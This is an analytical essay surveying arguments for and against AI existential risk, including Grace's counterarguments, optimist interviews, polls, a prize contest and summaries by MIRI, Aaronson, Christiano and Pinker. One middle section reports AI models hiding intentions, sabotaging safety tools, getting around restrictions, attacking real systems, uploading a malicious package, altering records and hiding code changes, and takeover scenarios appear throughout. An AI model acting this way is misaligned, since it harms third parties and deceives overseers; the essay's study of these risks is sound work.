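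The reader assumed that superintelligent AI will come from systems that rapidly rewrite themselves. Such a system would either keep cycling through the same changes, which would not be very smart, or reach a point where it sees nothing left to fix. It would then be coherent by its own standards and, because it is smarter than people, by theirs too. Grace's example of the circular fruit ranking shows only that one repair can fail, whereas this system would make many. But the reader granted that the outcome may be different if AI systems build one another within an ordinary economy. Buyers would want systems they can trust, which may favour less agency, and catastrophe would be less likely. The reader suggested that disagreement about many of the gaps may depend mainly on whether someone expects an intelligence explosion.

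To repair the basic case, Jenner and Treutlein dropped utility maximization as unnecessary, while this reader restored it with an argument about self-modification. A skeptic who refuted one repair would still have to answer the other.

Grace argued that for most goals, taking over the universe isn't worth the trouble. The reader also objected that if even one superintelligent agent has a goal for which it is worth the trouble, that agent will try. Her argument therefore has to hold for every superintelligent agent, unless the others can stop the one that tries.

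### What generated faces show

Grace's comparison between learning faces and learning human values drew the longest argument in the comments. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for its pessimism about AI, answered on Twitter: "wake me when the allegedly maximally-facelike image looks human".

Commenters disagreed about what that image would be. One took it to be the most typical face a generator can produce, made one, and got a picture of a normal-looking person. Others said it would be the image that scores highest with a classifier, a program that judges whether a picture shows a face. When software searches for that image, the result usually doesn't look like a face at all.

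The second group had the better account of what an agent does. Someone who wants a very good essay looks for the one that scores highest on quality, not the most typical one, so their measure of quality has to stay accurate under a search that would expose its mistakes. An agent looking for the best plan would test its learned values in the same way. Grace's defenders replied that image generators don't work like this, and that future AI may not either. They also pointed out that she had made only the narrower claim that learned models of complicated things don't leave out important parts the way people once feared.

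Much of the thread was about who had feared this. Some commenters insisted that the worry had always been that an AI would know what people value and not care, and one said they had been explaining this about every two weeks for a decade. Others quoted a 2008 passage in which Yudkowsky mocked the idea of training a neural network on winning and losing chess games to generate winning moves. Chess programs later learned in much that way. The passage suggests that at least some early pessimism was about learning itself, so Grace was arguing against a position people had held, although many worried people no longer did.

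The researcher Ege Erdil raised what may be the best objection. People are nearly perfect judges of faces, so they notice when a generator gets one wrong. They are much worse at judging whether a plan is good. An AI that learned to recognize good plans from human judgments would also learn the mistakes in those judgments, and nobody would notice. This is the sensor problem again. The faces are good evidence that AI can learn a complicated concept, but they don't show much about what happens when an agent searches for the outcome that best fits it.

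### Whose argument was it?

If the basic case survives only in a restated form, Grace may have tested an argument that its defenders don't hold. Jenner and Treutlein recognized her outline as close to their own, which is good evidence that she stated the case fairly, but others objected. One commenter said that people had discussed the differences between AI and corporations at length, so it was Grace's own fault that her outline left them out. Another had never seen a case for doom that required perfect alignment, and noted that Yudkowsky asks only for an AI that will not kill literally everyone.

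Jenner and Treutlein partly clarified what people had meant all along and partly replaced their claim with one that is easier to defend. The sensor example was older than Grace's essay, so on that point she had tested a loose summary of a better argument. But they changed the claim when they moved from "somewhat superhuman" AI to AI that eventually becomes powerful enough. This makes the conclusion harder to refute but less alarming, since it leaves more time to improve alignment. It also adds premises, most importantly that trial and error will fail too soon. Grace could accept the whole restated argument as plausible and keep her conclusion that the risk is a reasonable concern but not overwhelmingly likely.

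The essay had mixed effects on its readers. One became more worried because they had expected stronger counterarguments. Another, who put the chance of catastrophe at about 80%, suggested listing the obstacles to each of Grace's sixteen pictures of a safe world, and thought the list might persuade people that catastrophe is overwhelmingly likely.

### Her pictures and the AI of 2026

Grace's pictures mostly describe a world with superhuman AI, and Grace wrote that "present systems aren't the concern". A picture that matches 2026 could still be wrong about later systems. But several pictures describe what customers buy and how trained systems behave, which people can already observe. Evidence narrows a gap in the case for risk if it supports the missing step, and widens the gap if it makes that step harder to believe.

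Grace's claim that pressure toward goal-directed AI is weak, with demand mostly for systems like GPT and DALL-E, has held up worst of her counterarguments. By late 2026 AI agents are in wide use. People give a system an objective, and it plans, runs software and checks its own results. Customers wanted the "high-level strategizing" automated, as predicted in the basic case, and this greatly narrows the gap she saw in that case.

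In the same picture, training never produces an agent unexpectedly. IBTimes UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward* describes an experiment, published in November 2025, in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks. The model began hiding its intentions, cooperating with malicious actors and sabotaging safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do so. The experiment shows that training can produce aims nobody intended, but not that it can produce an agent unexpectedly, because the researchers were already training the model to complete tasks.

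Her other picture about goals, of systems that try to make Walmart profitable without remaking the universe for it, has held up better, since most agents in use are like this. Customers have bought agents, which narrows one of Grace's two gaps about goals, but so far the agents don't look much like utility maximizers, which somewhat widens the other.

The evidence on values is harder to interpret. In Grace's picture, "We basically get what we trained for", as far as anyone can tell. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a set of unofficial notes on Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, supports her. According to the notes, monitoring found that the model got around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 responses and was clearly dishonest in fewer than one in 500,000, and it found no long-term strategic deception. These rates are low, but a widely used system gives so many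 responses that even rare failures add up, and monitoring counts only the failures it detects.

The rates also depend on the situation. In one set of coding tests, where testers wrote the beginning of the model's output, Mythos Preview acted destructively 18–25% of the time, compared with 40–48% for the older Claude Opus 4.6.

Then, in July 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that several Anthropic models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives more detail. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs, and an internal research model attacked other outside systems. The testers had told the models that they were in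 a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

Mythos 5's mistaken belief that its target was part of an exercise explains only part of what it did. That part seems to support Grace, because a model that attacks a target for this reason is doing what its testers asked. But when Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging that real harm had become more likely.

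Anthropic judged the models' actions misaligned but narrow. It said that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide evidence and never coordinated with other agents, and that some tried to stop the task. Anthropic was assessing its own products, but if its description is accurate, the models failed to restrain themselves while pursuing an assigned task. Their behavior fits Grace's picture of agents with short-term goals, but it also shows that an agent can do damage outside its task without a larger plan.

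Other cases fit her pictures less well. In case studies from the summer of 2026, Anthropic described models that pursued motives of their own against a user's instructions, for instance by protecting another model or steering a human coworker. Some altered records or hid a change to code. Such concealment undermines the phrase "as far as we can tell", on which the picture depends. Overall, the evidence widens the gap about values for ordinary use, where systems mostly do what people ask, but narrows it for agents under pressure, the cases the worried side cares about most.

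Grace also thought that distrust might keep agents out of some jobs. So far, agents have been widely used even though developers have published accounts of their misbehaviour. Distrust has had more effect on the conditions of use. According to *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, Anthropic urged the organizations that received Mythos Preview not to run it unmonitored. This weakens Grace's counterargument a little, but we don't yet know whether people will give agents the jobs where trust matters most.

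These incidents provide little evidence about the gaps concerning takeover. A model that breaks into a company's website shows skill at hacking, but that doesn't show that intelligence outweighs money, allies and legal rights, or that taking over would serve the model's goals. The incidents don't change the comparison with corporations either.

Some evidence now bears on Jenner and Treutlein's crux about trial and error. Earlier tests found that leading models would resort to blackmail in invented scenarios, and Anthropic says it has since made substantial progress on those tests. Developers found a fault and reduced it, as Grace would hope. But Jenner and Treutlein expected alignment techniques to work for a while before failing, so they could have predicted the same progress.

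## How else have people worried about AI collected the case against worry?

Grace worked alone, looking for weaknesses in her own side's argument. Others have interviewed optimists, compiled lists of arguments, paid for essays, or tried to speak as a skeptic would.

### Interviews with optimists

In 2019 Asya Bergal, Robert Long and others at AI Impacts interviewed researchers who thought people would probably develop advanced AI safely. They spoke to Christiano, the economist Robin Hanson, the computer scientist Ernest Davis, and Rohin Shah and Adam Gleave, who were doctoral students at an AI safety center in Berkeley. In *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*, Bergal (2020) wrote that all of them seemed to expect AI to improve gradually rather than in one jump. Christiano, Shah and Gleave also thought researchers would probably fix problems as they found them.

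Shah combined the two ideas in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019). He argued that if AI improves step by step, it will fail in small ways before it can fail in a way that kills everyone, and people will learn from the small failures. He knew that pessimists expect developers to patch the surface fault, release the system again and hope for the best. He offered fairness as a counterexample. After someone noticed that AI systems treated people unfairly, researchers did a great deal of work on the problem. Companies kept using the systems in the meantime, which Shah thought was right because the benefits outweighed the harm. A pessimist could use the same example to show that companies keep selling systems they know are faulty.

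Rohin Shah guessed that there was about a 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against humans, even without extra effort from people concerned about the long-term future. This estimate excludes other kinds of AI catastrophe. It also depends heavily on gradual progress, because he put the chance of doom at 70% if progress came in a sudden jump. The two numbers are consistent only if the chance of a jump is at most about one in seven (0.10 ÷ 0.70). In the discussion under Bergal's *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, Shah said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%.

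Christiano's estimate was similar. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he said that failure to align AI makes the future about 10% worse in expectation, though he called the number made up. One of his reasons was that few things can be that bad, since a hundred such dangers would leave almost nothing of the future's value. The argument is odd because the future might really be worth very little. One reader imagined ten death stars near Earth, each very likely to destroy it. The future's expected value would then be tiny, but that is no reason to think the death stars can't exist.

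His better reason was that there are several chances to avoid disaster, which he called "saving throws" after the dice rolls that let a character in a role-playing game escape harm. There may be no real problem. If there is one, people may cope with it just by trying, solve it on paper in advance, or decline to build AI that would destroy what they value. If, to invent a number, each of these four had a 40% chance of averting disaster and they were independent, all four would fail only about 13% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Christiano pointed out that they are not independent. An incompetent society is more likely to fail at several at once, though partial success at one can make up for weakness in another.

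In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave* (2019), Gleave said he found the traditional arguments for risk unconvincing, which accounted for 40% of his overall view. He said they go from the existence of a superintelligent AI to everyone's death without filling in the steps between, and that such a system would have to outsmart all of humanity, starting without property or legal protection. He gave a 10% chance that the problem is as hard as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes, and a 20–30% chance that people will solve it almost regardless of what anyone does now. In the remaining cases, safety work might determine whether the problem gets solved.

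Hanson disagreed with the worried side much more. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was too early to put much effort into the problem, and compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war or social media addiction. His argument depends on how "lumpy" progress is. Suppose human-level AI is on average two centuries away. If it arrives in one unpredictable leap, the chance is about 1 in 200 every year, which is high enough to justify preparing now. If it needs thousands of small advances, it will take roughly the expected time, and people will see it coming. Hanson thought the second case more likely, because most innovation consists of many small improvements, and he put human-level AI at least a century away.

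The forecast looks poor after seven years of very fast progress. The claim about small steps has held up better, but it is less reassuring than it sounded, since many small steps can follow one another quickly. Shah had made the same distinction. He meant that gradual progress has no jumps, though it might still be fast in calendar time.

Few methods are better than interviews for learning what optimists think. The interviewees spoke for themselves and could edit the transcripts before publication, so they would almost certainly recognize the views as their own. An opponent's summary can be wrong in ways that surprise both people. Hanson recalled that he had once responded to an essay by Christiano as an argument about agency problems, the losses that arise when someone acts on another's behalf. Christiano replied that he had not been making that argument, which baffled Hanson, who had thought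 it was the whole point.

The weakness is AI Impacts' choice of people. Shah and Christiano were optimists mainly by comparison with MIRI, since a 10% chance of catastrophe is roughly where the concerned camp begins. Gleave thought that advanced AI had a 60–70% chance of posing a significant risk of harm without more safety work. Of the four whose reasons appear here, only Hanson was clearly outside the concerned camp. He complained that the worried side rushed to answer careless remarks by famous people and neglected its longest-standing and most thoughtful critics.

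Bergal was struck by how few of the arguments were technical. For example, whether researchers will repair a broken system or just patch it is a question about institutions, which economists or sociologists might answer better than programmers. She thought this question was a large part of the dispute with MIRI, and Jenner and Treutlein later identified nearly the same crux. She did not report that the interviews had changed anyone's estimate. At least one reader replied to Hanson at length, in *Thoughts on Robin Hanson's AI Impacts interview*, and disagreed with almost everything he said.

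Christiano said he would change his mind if he saw AI systems behave well to win trust and later betray it, despite modest efforts to prevent this. His 2026 warning about loss of control is not directly comparable with his earlier 10% estimate, but he now sounds a good deal more worried than he did in the 2019 interview, so citing that interview as the case for optimism may misrepresent his current view.

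### A catalogue and a poll

*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) is tidier than the long, uneven transcripts that interviews produce. It sets out each argument in a few numbered premises and lists counterarguments underneath. Grace's 2022 essay was a step toward it.

The "second species" argument is the easiest to follow:

1. Humans dominate other animals mainly because of their superior abilities to think and coordinate.
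2. Another "species" with abilities superior to those of humans would therefore dominate humans in the same way.
3. AI will in effect be such a species.
4. So AI will dominate humans.

Two of the counterarguments come from Grace's 2022 essay: human power rests more on shared knowledge than on individual intelligence, and clever animals don't generally rule less clever ones. A third is that domination need not mean extinction, since powerful countries arguably control weaker ones without wiping them out, and most colonies eventually became independent. AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, a fuller page on the same argument, adds the example of a calculator, which is better than every human at arithmetic but doesn't dominate anyone.

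The objection about shared knowledge is the best of these, though Grace had already noticed that it can also strengthen the case for risk. The comparison with colonies is weaker. Colonized people could organize, fight and make themselves hard to rule, and their rulers often needed their labor, whereas an AI economy might not need human labor.

For most of the arguments for risk, Grace and Young named people who had discussed the argument favorably. Young estimated an 80% chance that each person had endorsed it at the time. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, one of those named for the second species argument, liked it as an aid to intuition but called it "very far from airtight logic". Grace and Young named no one for the counterarguments, so a reader can't tell which skeptics hold them.

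A commenter on *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* found its counterarguments consistently bad, as if the two authors had not been talking to good critics, and offered others. One was that current AI systems already understand human motives rather well because they learn from human writing. Another was that AI may make it easier for rivals to cooperate. Countries could use software that spots military trucks in satellite images to check that others are keeping a treaty, and a neutral AI inspector could watch a weapons laboratory without leaking its secrets. The commenter belonged to a community devoted to promoting the case for risk, so this was another case of the worried side improving the skeptics' arguments.

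Grace and Young also tested the arguments on the public. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* describes four polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the main poll. Grace called the polls "small and scrappy". Participants estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood again.

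In the first poll, each argument came with its counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimate of the risk, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Many of those who lowered it also said they found the argument for risk fairly compelling. Grace and Young removed the counterarguments for the main poll, where 20% of participants raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it unchanged. The mean estimate started at 24% and rose by about 1.3 percentage points. The starting median was 11%.

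The study also included a control, an "argument" that AI might threaten humanity because it could contribute a lot to music production. It raised estimates less than most of the others, but participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for compellingness and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. Much of the change in estimates must be noise, and people may be responding to being shown an argument as much as to its content.

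The arguments that raised estimates most were about familiar human processes getting out of hand: people using AI to impose values that others would hate, dangerous new technologies, and events moving too fast to control. Arguments about AI agents with bad goals came next. Expert opinion did worst, although people constantly cite it in public. One reader plausibly suggested that this was because the text mentioned experts who put the risk at around 5%, which someone who has just answered 11% may take as a reason to lower their estimate.

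These results don't show which counterarguments would persuade a worried expert, or which ones skeptics think are best. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those least familiar with ideas from AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. The arguments for risk may persuade those who study them, or people may study them because they are already worried. If many skeptics have never encountered these arguments, a list of rebuttals will not describe how they think.

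### Paying to be proved wrong

The Future Fund, a charity backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, announced a competition in September 2022 with prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its main assumptions about AI. FTX collapsed that November, before the fund could award them. Within weeks, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk since renamed Coefficient Giving, promised a replacement (Schukraft, 2022, *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*). Any work posted after 23 September 2022 was eligible, so people could still enter what they had started for the Future Fund's competition.

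Schukraft and Favaloro (2023), in *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, asked for essays that would influence Open Philanthropy's views on either when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive or the risk of catastrophe if it did. They defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at human cost or less. Open Philanthropy set a deadline of 31 May 2023 and offered $225,000 across six prizes, the largest worth $50,000.

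*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports that the contest received 135 submissions. Good Ventures' *AI Worldviews Contest Winners* lists the winners as Quintin Pope, David Wheaton, Zach Freitas-Groff, Michael Cohen, Alex Bates, and the team of Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. Open Philanthropy separately gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its report on a 2022 forecasting tournament.

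Halperin, Mazlish and Chow argued from interest rates. Suppose investors expected AI to transform the world within about 30 years. If they thought it would go well, they would expect to be much richer later, and so would have less reason to save now. If they thought it would kill everyone, they would also have less reason to save, because nobody would be alive to spend the money. Either way, fewer people would want to lend and more would want to borrow, and long-term interest rates would rise. A standard textbook formula for the real interest rate, the rate after inflation, makes this more exact:

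> real interest rate = impatience + (expected growth × how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people) + yearly chance of death

In an invented example with impatience at 1%, growth at 2% and a multiplier of 1, the real rate is 3%, ignoring ordinary mortality. It rises to 11% if investors come to expect 10% growth, and to 6% if they instead expect growth to stay at 2% with a 3% chance of extinction each year. Actual long-term real rates were low, so the three concluded that markets expected neither kind of transformation soon.

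The argument is clever because it covers both good and bad outcomes, and because it uses the opinions of people with money at stake instead of those of a few enthusiasts. But it only concerns timing, so someone who accepts it could still think that AGI will be deadly whenever it comes. It also depends on investors having thought seriously about AI. Many probably had not in early 2023, so while low interest rates are good evidence of what investors believed, they are weaker evidence that those beliefs were right.

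A reader inferred from the winning essays that the funder was now less worried, and asked by how much. One of the organizers answered that people shouldn't assume the essays had moved even the judges' views very far. The contest was meant to find the best challenges to the funder's outlook, so it was unsurprising that the winners mostly challenged it. Staff opinions varied, and other staff might have chosen different winners.

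Prizes have an advantage over lists because the entrants argue for themselves, often at essay length and with real effort. But the funder's judges decided which arguments were best, and skeptics had no vote. A prize also aims to change someone's mind, and by that standard the contest achieved little. It may still have been worth the money if the organizers learned that their views could withstand 135 attempts to change them. An outsider can't easily tell whether the views were that strong or the judges were hard to persuade.

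### Speaking for the skeptics

Liron Shapira, a commentator who worries about AI and hosts the podcast Doom Debates, prepared to debate Hanson in 2024 by arguing as Hanson. He treated this as an ideological Turing test, and it was harder for him than it sounds.

A year earlier, Shapira had replied to a post in which Hanson restated his view of AI risk. He thought Hanson passed the ideological Turing test with one summary of the pessimists' position, but talked past them in much of the rest. He had more trouble with Hanson's own reasoning, which infers what AI will do partly from long-run economic trends, because he could not work out when that kind of inference is allowed. He wrote that nobody would use economic history to predict whether a 100-megaton bomb on New York would wipe out humanity, because we would work out what the explosion does, and he asked why we should use it for AI.

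That may be a good objection, but Hanson must have some answer to it, so a person who raises it can't yet pass for him. Hanson gave part of his answer in the comments. He wrote that Shapira kept imagining one AI far more intelligent than everything else, but that an AI gets there only after outgrowing its rivals, so its later superintelligence can't explain why its owners failed to notice and stop its early growth. He added that if historical trends are a bad guide to how fast an AI could grow, Shapira had offered no other basis for an estimate. Another reader, who shared Yudkowsky's outlook, admitted trying and failing to understand Hanson well enough to steelman him.

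Role-play is the most demanding of these methods because the person doing it has to produce the opponent's next reply as well as list his conclusions. Shapira's version fell short of Caplan's test, since listeners knew who was speaking and no panel of Hanson's supporters had to pick out the impostor. But Shapira was going to debate Hanson afterward, so he had a strong reason to get Hanson's view right.

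Noah Birnbaum, an undergraduate, compiled the best arguments he could find against AI as an existential threat because he had been to a meetup where people were very confident about AI risk but had not heard many of the counterarguments. His list included international competition, the difficulty of choosing a comparison class for AI, disagreement between superforecasters and AI experts, and Knightian uncertainty, the kind nobody can honestly put a number on.

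He also argued that long arguments tend to fail. If a case for doom needs six steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole case is only 26% likely. A reader replied that the same reasoning works in reverse. For things to go well, people have to understand how to give an AI its aims, avoid serious bugs, solve problems of politics and coordination, and so on. At 80% each, six such steps also come to 26%. The result depends on which outcome someone divides into steps, and a similar objection applies to Christiano's saving throws.

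Several readers objected to the whole project. They said that collecting everything on one side of a dispute is bound to let in weak arguments, and that a writer should instead weigh the best models from both sides or at least say how strong each argument is. Their main example was Yann LeCun's claim that the urge to dominate is a social trait that doesn't come with intelligence. One reader considered the claim 99% refuted and thought it did not belong on the list.

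Birnbaum answered that nobody can be completely sure of a rebuttal, so even an argument with a good reply should move people a little. He also said that the best arguments for a position can still be pretty bad. He thought LeCun's achievements were a reason to take him seriously, and he left out his own ratings because readers could supply theirs.

He was right that a rebutted argument keeps some weight, but an argument that is 99% refuted should move a reader very little, and a list presents it the same way as every other argument. AI Impacts' first poll suggests that readers respond partly to how much there is on each side. If so, padding a list will mislead them. Ratings of each argument's strength, preferably by skeptics, would have helped. The readers who judged Birnbaum's list were mostly worried about AI, and none of them suggested asking LeCun whether the list stated his argument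 properly.

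## How have optimists stated the pessimists' case?

Anyone who argues that the pessimists are wrong first has to say what the pessimists believe. Readers can check such accounts against a short statement that pessimists wrote themselves, MIRI's *The Problem*. MIRI posted it on the discussion site LessWrong in August 2025, having put it on its own website that February. It makes five points:

1. **AI will not stop at human level.** Computers usually pass people soon after they can do a task at all. AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about the game of Go to beating any human in three days.
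2. **Superintelligent AI will very likely pursue goals.** Long projects in a surprising world take persistence. The chess program Stockfish changes its plans at every obstacle but never stops trying to win. A more general system like this would treat people who try to shut it down, or to change its goal, as obstacles too.
3. **Those goals will very likely be the wrong ones.** Developers grow AI systems through training and do not design what happens inside them. Evolution "trained" humans to have descendants, and humans ended up wanting sweet and fatty food. Tests cannot settle the matter, because a system with no real chance to take over has every reason to behave well.
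4. **Superintelligent AI with the wrong goals would kill everyone.** Almost any goal gives a reason to use the resources people live on and to remove possible rivals. A system that thinks ten thousand times faster than people would do about two hundred years of thinking every week.
5. **Governments can still prevent this.** They would need a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence and, before that, the means to shut the most advanced projects down.

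Points 2 to 4 are the basic case. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response, so the statement represents the most pessimistic part of the concerned camp. It is also newer than some of the summaries below, so where a summary from 2022 differs from it, the optimist may have misread MIRI, or MIRI may have changed its position.

### Orthodox and Reform

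The computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote *Reform AI Alignment* (2022) partway through a year at OpenAI. In it, he responded to the jibe that AI alignment is a religion by saying that it was now big enough to have a "Reform" branch, to which he belonged, alongside the "Orthodox" branch of Yudkowsky and MIRI. He contrasted the two on eight points.

In his account, the Orthodox fear a deceptive AI that pursues a strange utility function. They expect it to go from looking harmless to plotting everyone's death within hours or days, and they think intelligence alone can get it whatever it needs from the physical world. They see little use in public outreach. Reform believers worry at least as much about bad people using powerful AI. They expect a slow disaster that well-informed people see coming for decades but cannot organize to prevent, and they want both the public and mainstream science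 on their side.

Aaronson's biggest omission is MIRI's third point. He reports that the Orthodox fear an AI with strange goals, but doesn't explain why they expect its goals to be strange. His list describes their beliefs and behavior, with hardly any of their reasons.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the scenario "AI 2027", replied for the Orthodox in the comments. He called four of the eight points lopsided but basically right and the other four mischaracterizations. He wrote that even Yudkowsky had often spoken of a takeoff lasting something like six months. He said the Orthodox would love mainstream science to join them but doubted that it would move fast enough. They agreed that an AI needs electricity and some way to act on the world, but thought a smart one would get these fairly easily, by playing dumb, persuading people or hacking.

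Aaronson called these "quibbles", since the two sides still differed on every axis he had named. He was right about speed, because he proposed calling any takeoff of a year or less fast, and six months meets that definition. But "hours or days" is much easier to laugh at than "six months", and an AI that creates factories by thinking is easier to laugh at than one that deceives people until it has factories. MIRI's later statement supports Kokotajlo on this, describing a system that makes itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike.

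Aaronson's point about outreach shows why dates matter, because it described a position that its holders were already giving up. Kokotajlo accepted the point as roughly fair in 2022, yet MIRI wrote *The Problem* to inform governments and voters. In a comment under *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay by critics of MIRI, Yudkowsky recalled that in the early 2020s he stopped expecting technical work on alignment to finish in time, and that MIRI mostly turned to warning the world.

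Scott Aaronson's labels for the two sides annoyed people more than the details of his account did. In the LessWrong discussion *Scott Aaronson on Reform AI Alignment*, one reader complained that "Orthodox" made one side sound hidebound while "Reform" made the other sound like people fixing something broken. Another thought Aaronson had drawn the line in the wrong place, and that the real division was an old one between Christiano and Yudkowsky.

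### Christiano's list

Christiano had set out that division himself five months earlier in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a response to Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting doom in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". Christiano listed 19 agreements and 27 disagreements, most without supporting argument.

The agreements come first and cover much of what MIRI would write in 2025. One is that AI will end up "wildly superhuman", with no natural stopping point near human level. Another is that training a system to earn reward does not generally make it want reward, and that systems with many different motives would behave well in training to keep their influence. A third is that humanity would have little chance of keeping control if very powerful unaligned systems were running somewhere, and could lose it in a sudden coup.

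Most of the disagreements are about how confident anyone can be, and about how much people can learn before the danger arrives. Christiano accused Yudkowsky of sliding between two claims:

- People must get alignment right on the first critical try, because a failure with a powerful enough system would be final.
- People can't learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before that try.

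Christiano accepted the first claim and rejected the second, since researchers can, for example, build small models of alignment failures and study how systems learn to deceive. MIRI later put both claims into one sentence, writing that people must solve many problems on the first critical try with "no prior experience solving the problem on weaker systems". Its reason for joining them is that many of the problems don't appear in weaker systems. Christiano had identified a real step in the pessimists' argument, and it is one of the best for a skeptic to attack.

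He also rejected the comparison with evolution, because developers can deliberately shape training and nobody steered evolution. He thought animal breeding was a closer parallel, and that people bred for friendliness would quite likely be friendly, though the method might fail at some level far beyond present human abilities. In response to stories in which an AI suddenly kills everyone with nanotechnology, he said he expected slightly weaker systems to have already greatly advanced human research or killed people "in more boring ways".

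Christiano's list of 46 items has small faults. One reader agreed with almost all of it but thought Christiano had misread a passage. Christiano took Yudkowsky to be dismissing the hope that AI could practise on millions of safe tasks and then build nanotechnology safely. The reader thought Yudkowsky was posing a dilemma: a system trained on weak tasks either stays too weak to build nanotechnology, or has learned something so general that it will kill people when they give it that job. Christiano also warned that he might have misunderstood Yudkowsky on AI systems keeping one another in check.

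Christiano wrote that he did not think Yudkowsky could pass an ideological Turing test for people who disagree with him. Another reader said Yudkowsky had admitted as much about the most promising approaches to alignment, but neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky took the test.

Christiano was better placed than most optimists to state the pessimists' case because he already agreed with half of it. He was an optimist only by comparison, and by 2022 he saw a "good chance" that AI would deliberately and permanently disempower humanity. In 2019 he had given even odds that humanity would rise to a new challenge with very high stakes, but he lowered those odds because of the response to COVID.

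### Superintelligence without the danger

Dan Williams, who writes the newsletter Conspicuous Cognition, is further from the pessimists. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, summed up what he calls the "superintelligence perspective" in three claims:

1. Within a few years, AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will greatly speed up progress.
2. This will quickly produce systems far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.
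3. Those systems will transform the world very soon after they arrive, perhaps packing a century of technological progress into a decade.

Williams includes only the first of MIRI's five points. None of the three claims concerns what goals the systems will have or whether anyone will survive them. Someone who looks forward to superintelligence could accept all three. Williams also says that all this will happen soon, which MIRI's case doesn't require. MIRI would be only "moderately surprised" if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away, and a superintelligence that took forty years to arrive could be just as deadly.

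Williams was describing a wider group than the pessimists, so the omission isn't a mistake, but it limits his conclusion that the best skeptical arguments show at most that the perspective is wrong about speed and scale, not direction. He supports this conclusion well. The length of software tasks that AI can complete has doubled every three to four months since 2024. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts, gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so in July 2025. But this evidence is about capability, and a skeptic who accepts all of it can still disagree about direction by denying that the systems will have bad goals.

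### What Pinker says the doomers think

In September and October 2026 the psychologist Steven Pinker exchanged open letters with Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write "AI 2027". Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most "doomer" scenarios preposterous, beginning with the one in which an AI uses human bodies as raw material for paperclips. He also argued that the doomers have a crude idea of intelligence, treating it as a quantity that rises from animals through dull and clever humans to superintelligence, or "perfect omniscience". He countered that real intelligence is good at some problems and not others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

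In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) did not recognize this as his argument. He wrote that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6, and that at some point AI will pass humans. He said his argument needs "nothing more complicated or philosophically dubious than this".

Pinker was partly right about the first half of his description. Alexander does think of intelligence as something a mind can have more or less of. He defended the idea by citing studies which found that mental abilities correlate in rats and primates as well as people, and he observed that the AI models best at translation also tend to be best at forecasting and writing sonnets.

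Pinker added the omniscience. Alexander's argument doesn't use it, and MIRI, which is much more pessimistic than Alexander, rejects it. MIRI grants that new technology takes testing, so a civilization thinking ten thousand times faster than ours would not necessarily invent things ten thousand times faster, just as a car a hundred times as fast would not let anyone buy groceries a hundred times as fast. But MIRI argues that a fast thinker would find ways to need fewer tests. Pinker could have disputed that claim, since it is where the two sides actually disagree about experiment.

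The paperclip AI matches MIRI's view only in part. MIRI believes that a superintelligence might take human bodies apart for their atoms. But paperclips are only an illustration, and MIRI thinks nobody can predict what goals such a system would have.

Pinker (2026) opened *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, his longer essay that November, by quoting a passage from "AI 2027". In it, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories, finds the remaining humans in its way, and kills almost all of them in 2030 with biological weapons. Pinker reported Alexander's estimates of the risk, between one in five and one in three. He also noted that 2027 was the most likely year in the team's forecast and that their medians were somewhat later. This is fairer than "perfect omniscience", because Alexander did put his name to the scenario. Still, the passage shows only how extinction might happen,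 and it gives a reader who finds it absurd no reason to expect anything like it.

### "No standard argument to respond to"

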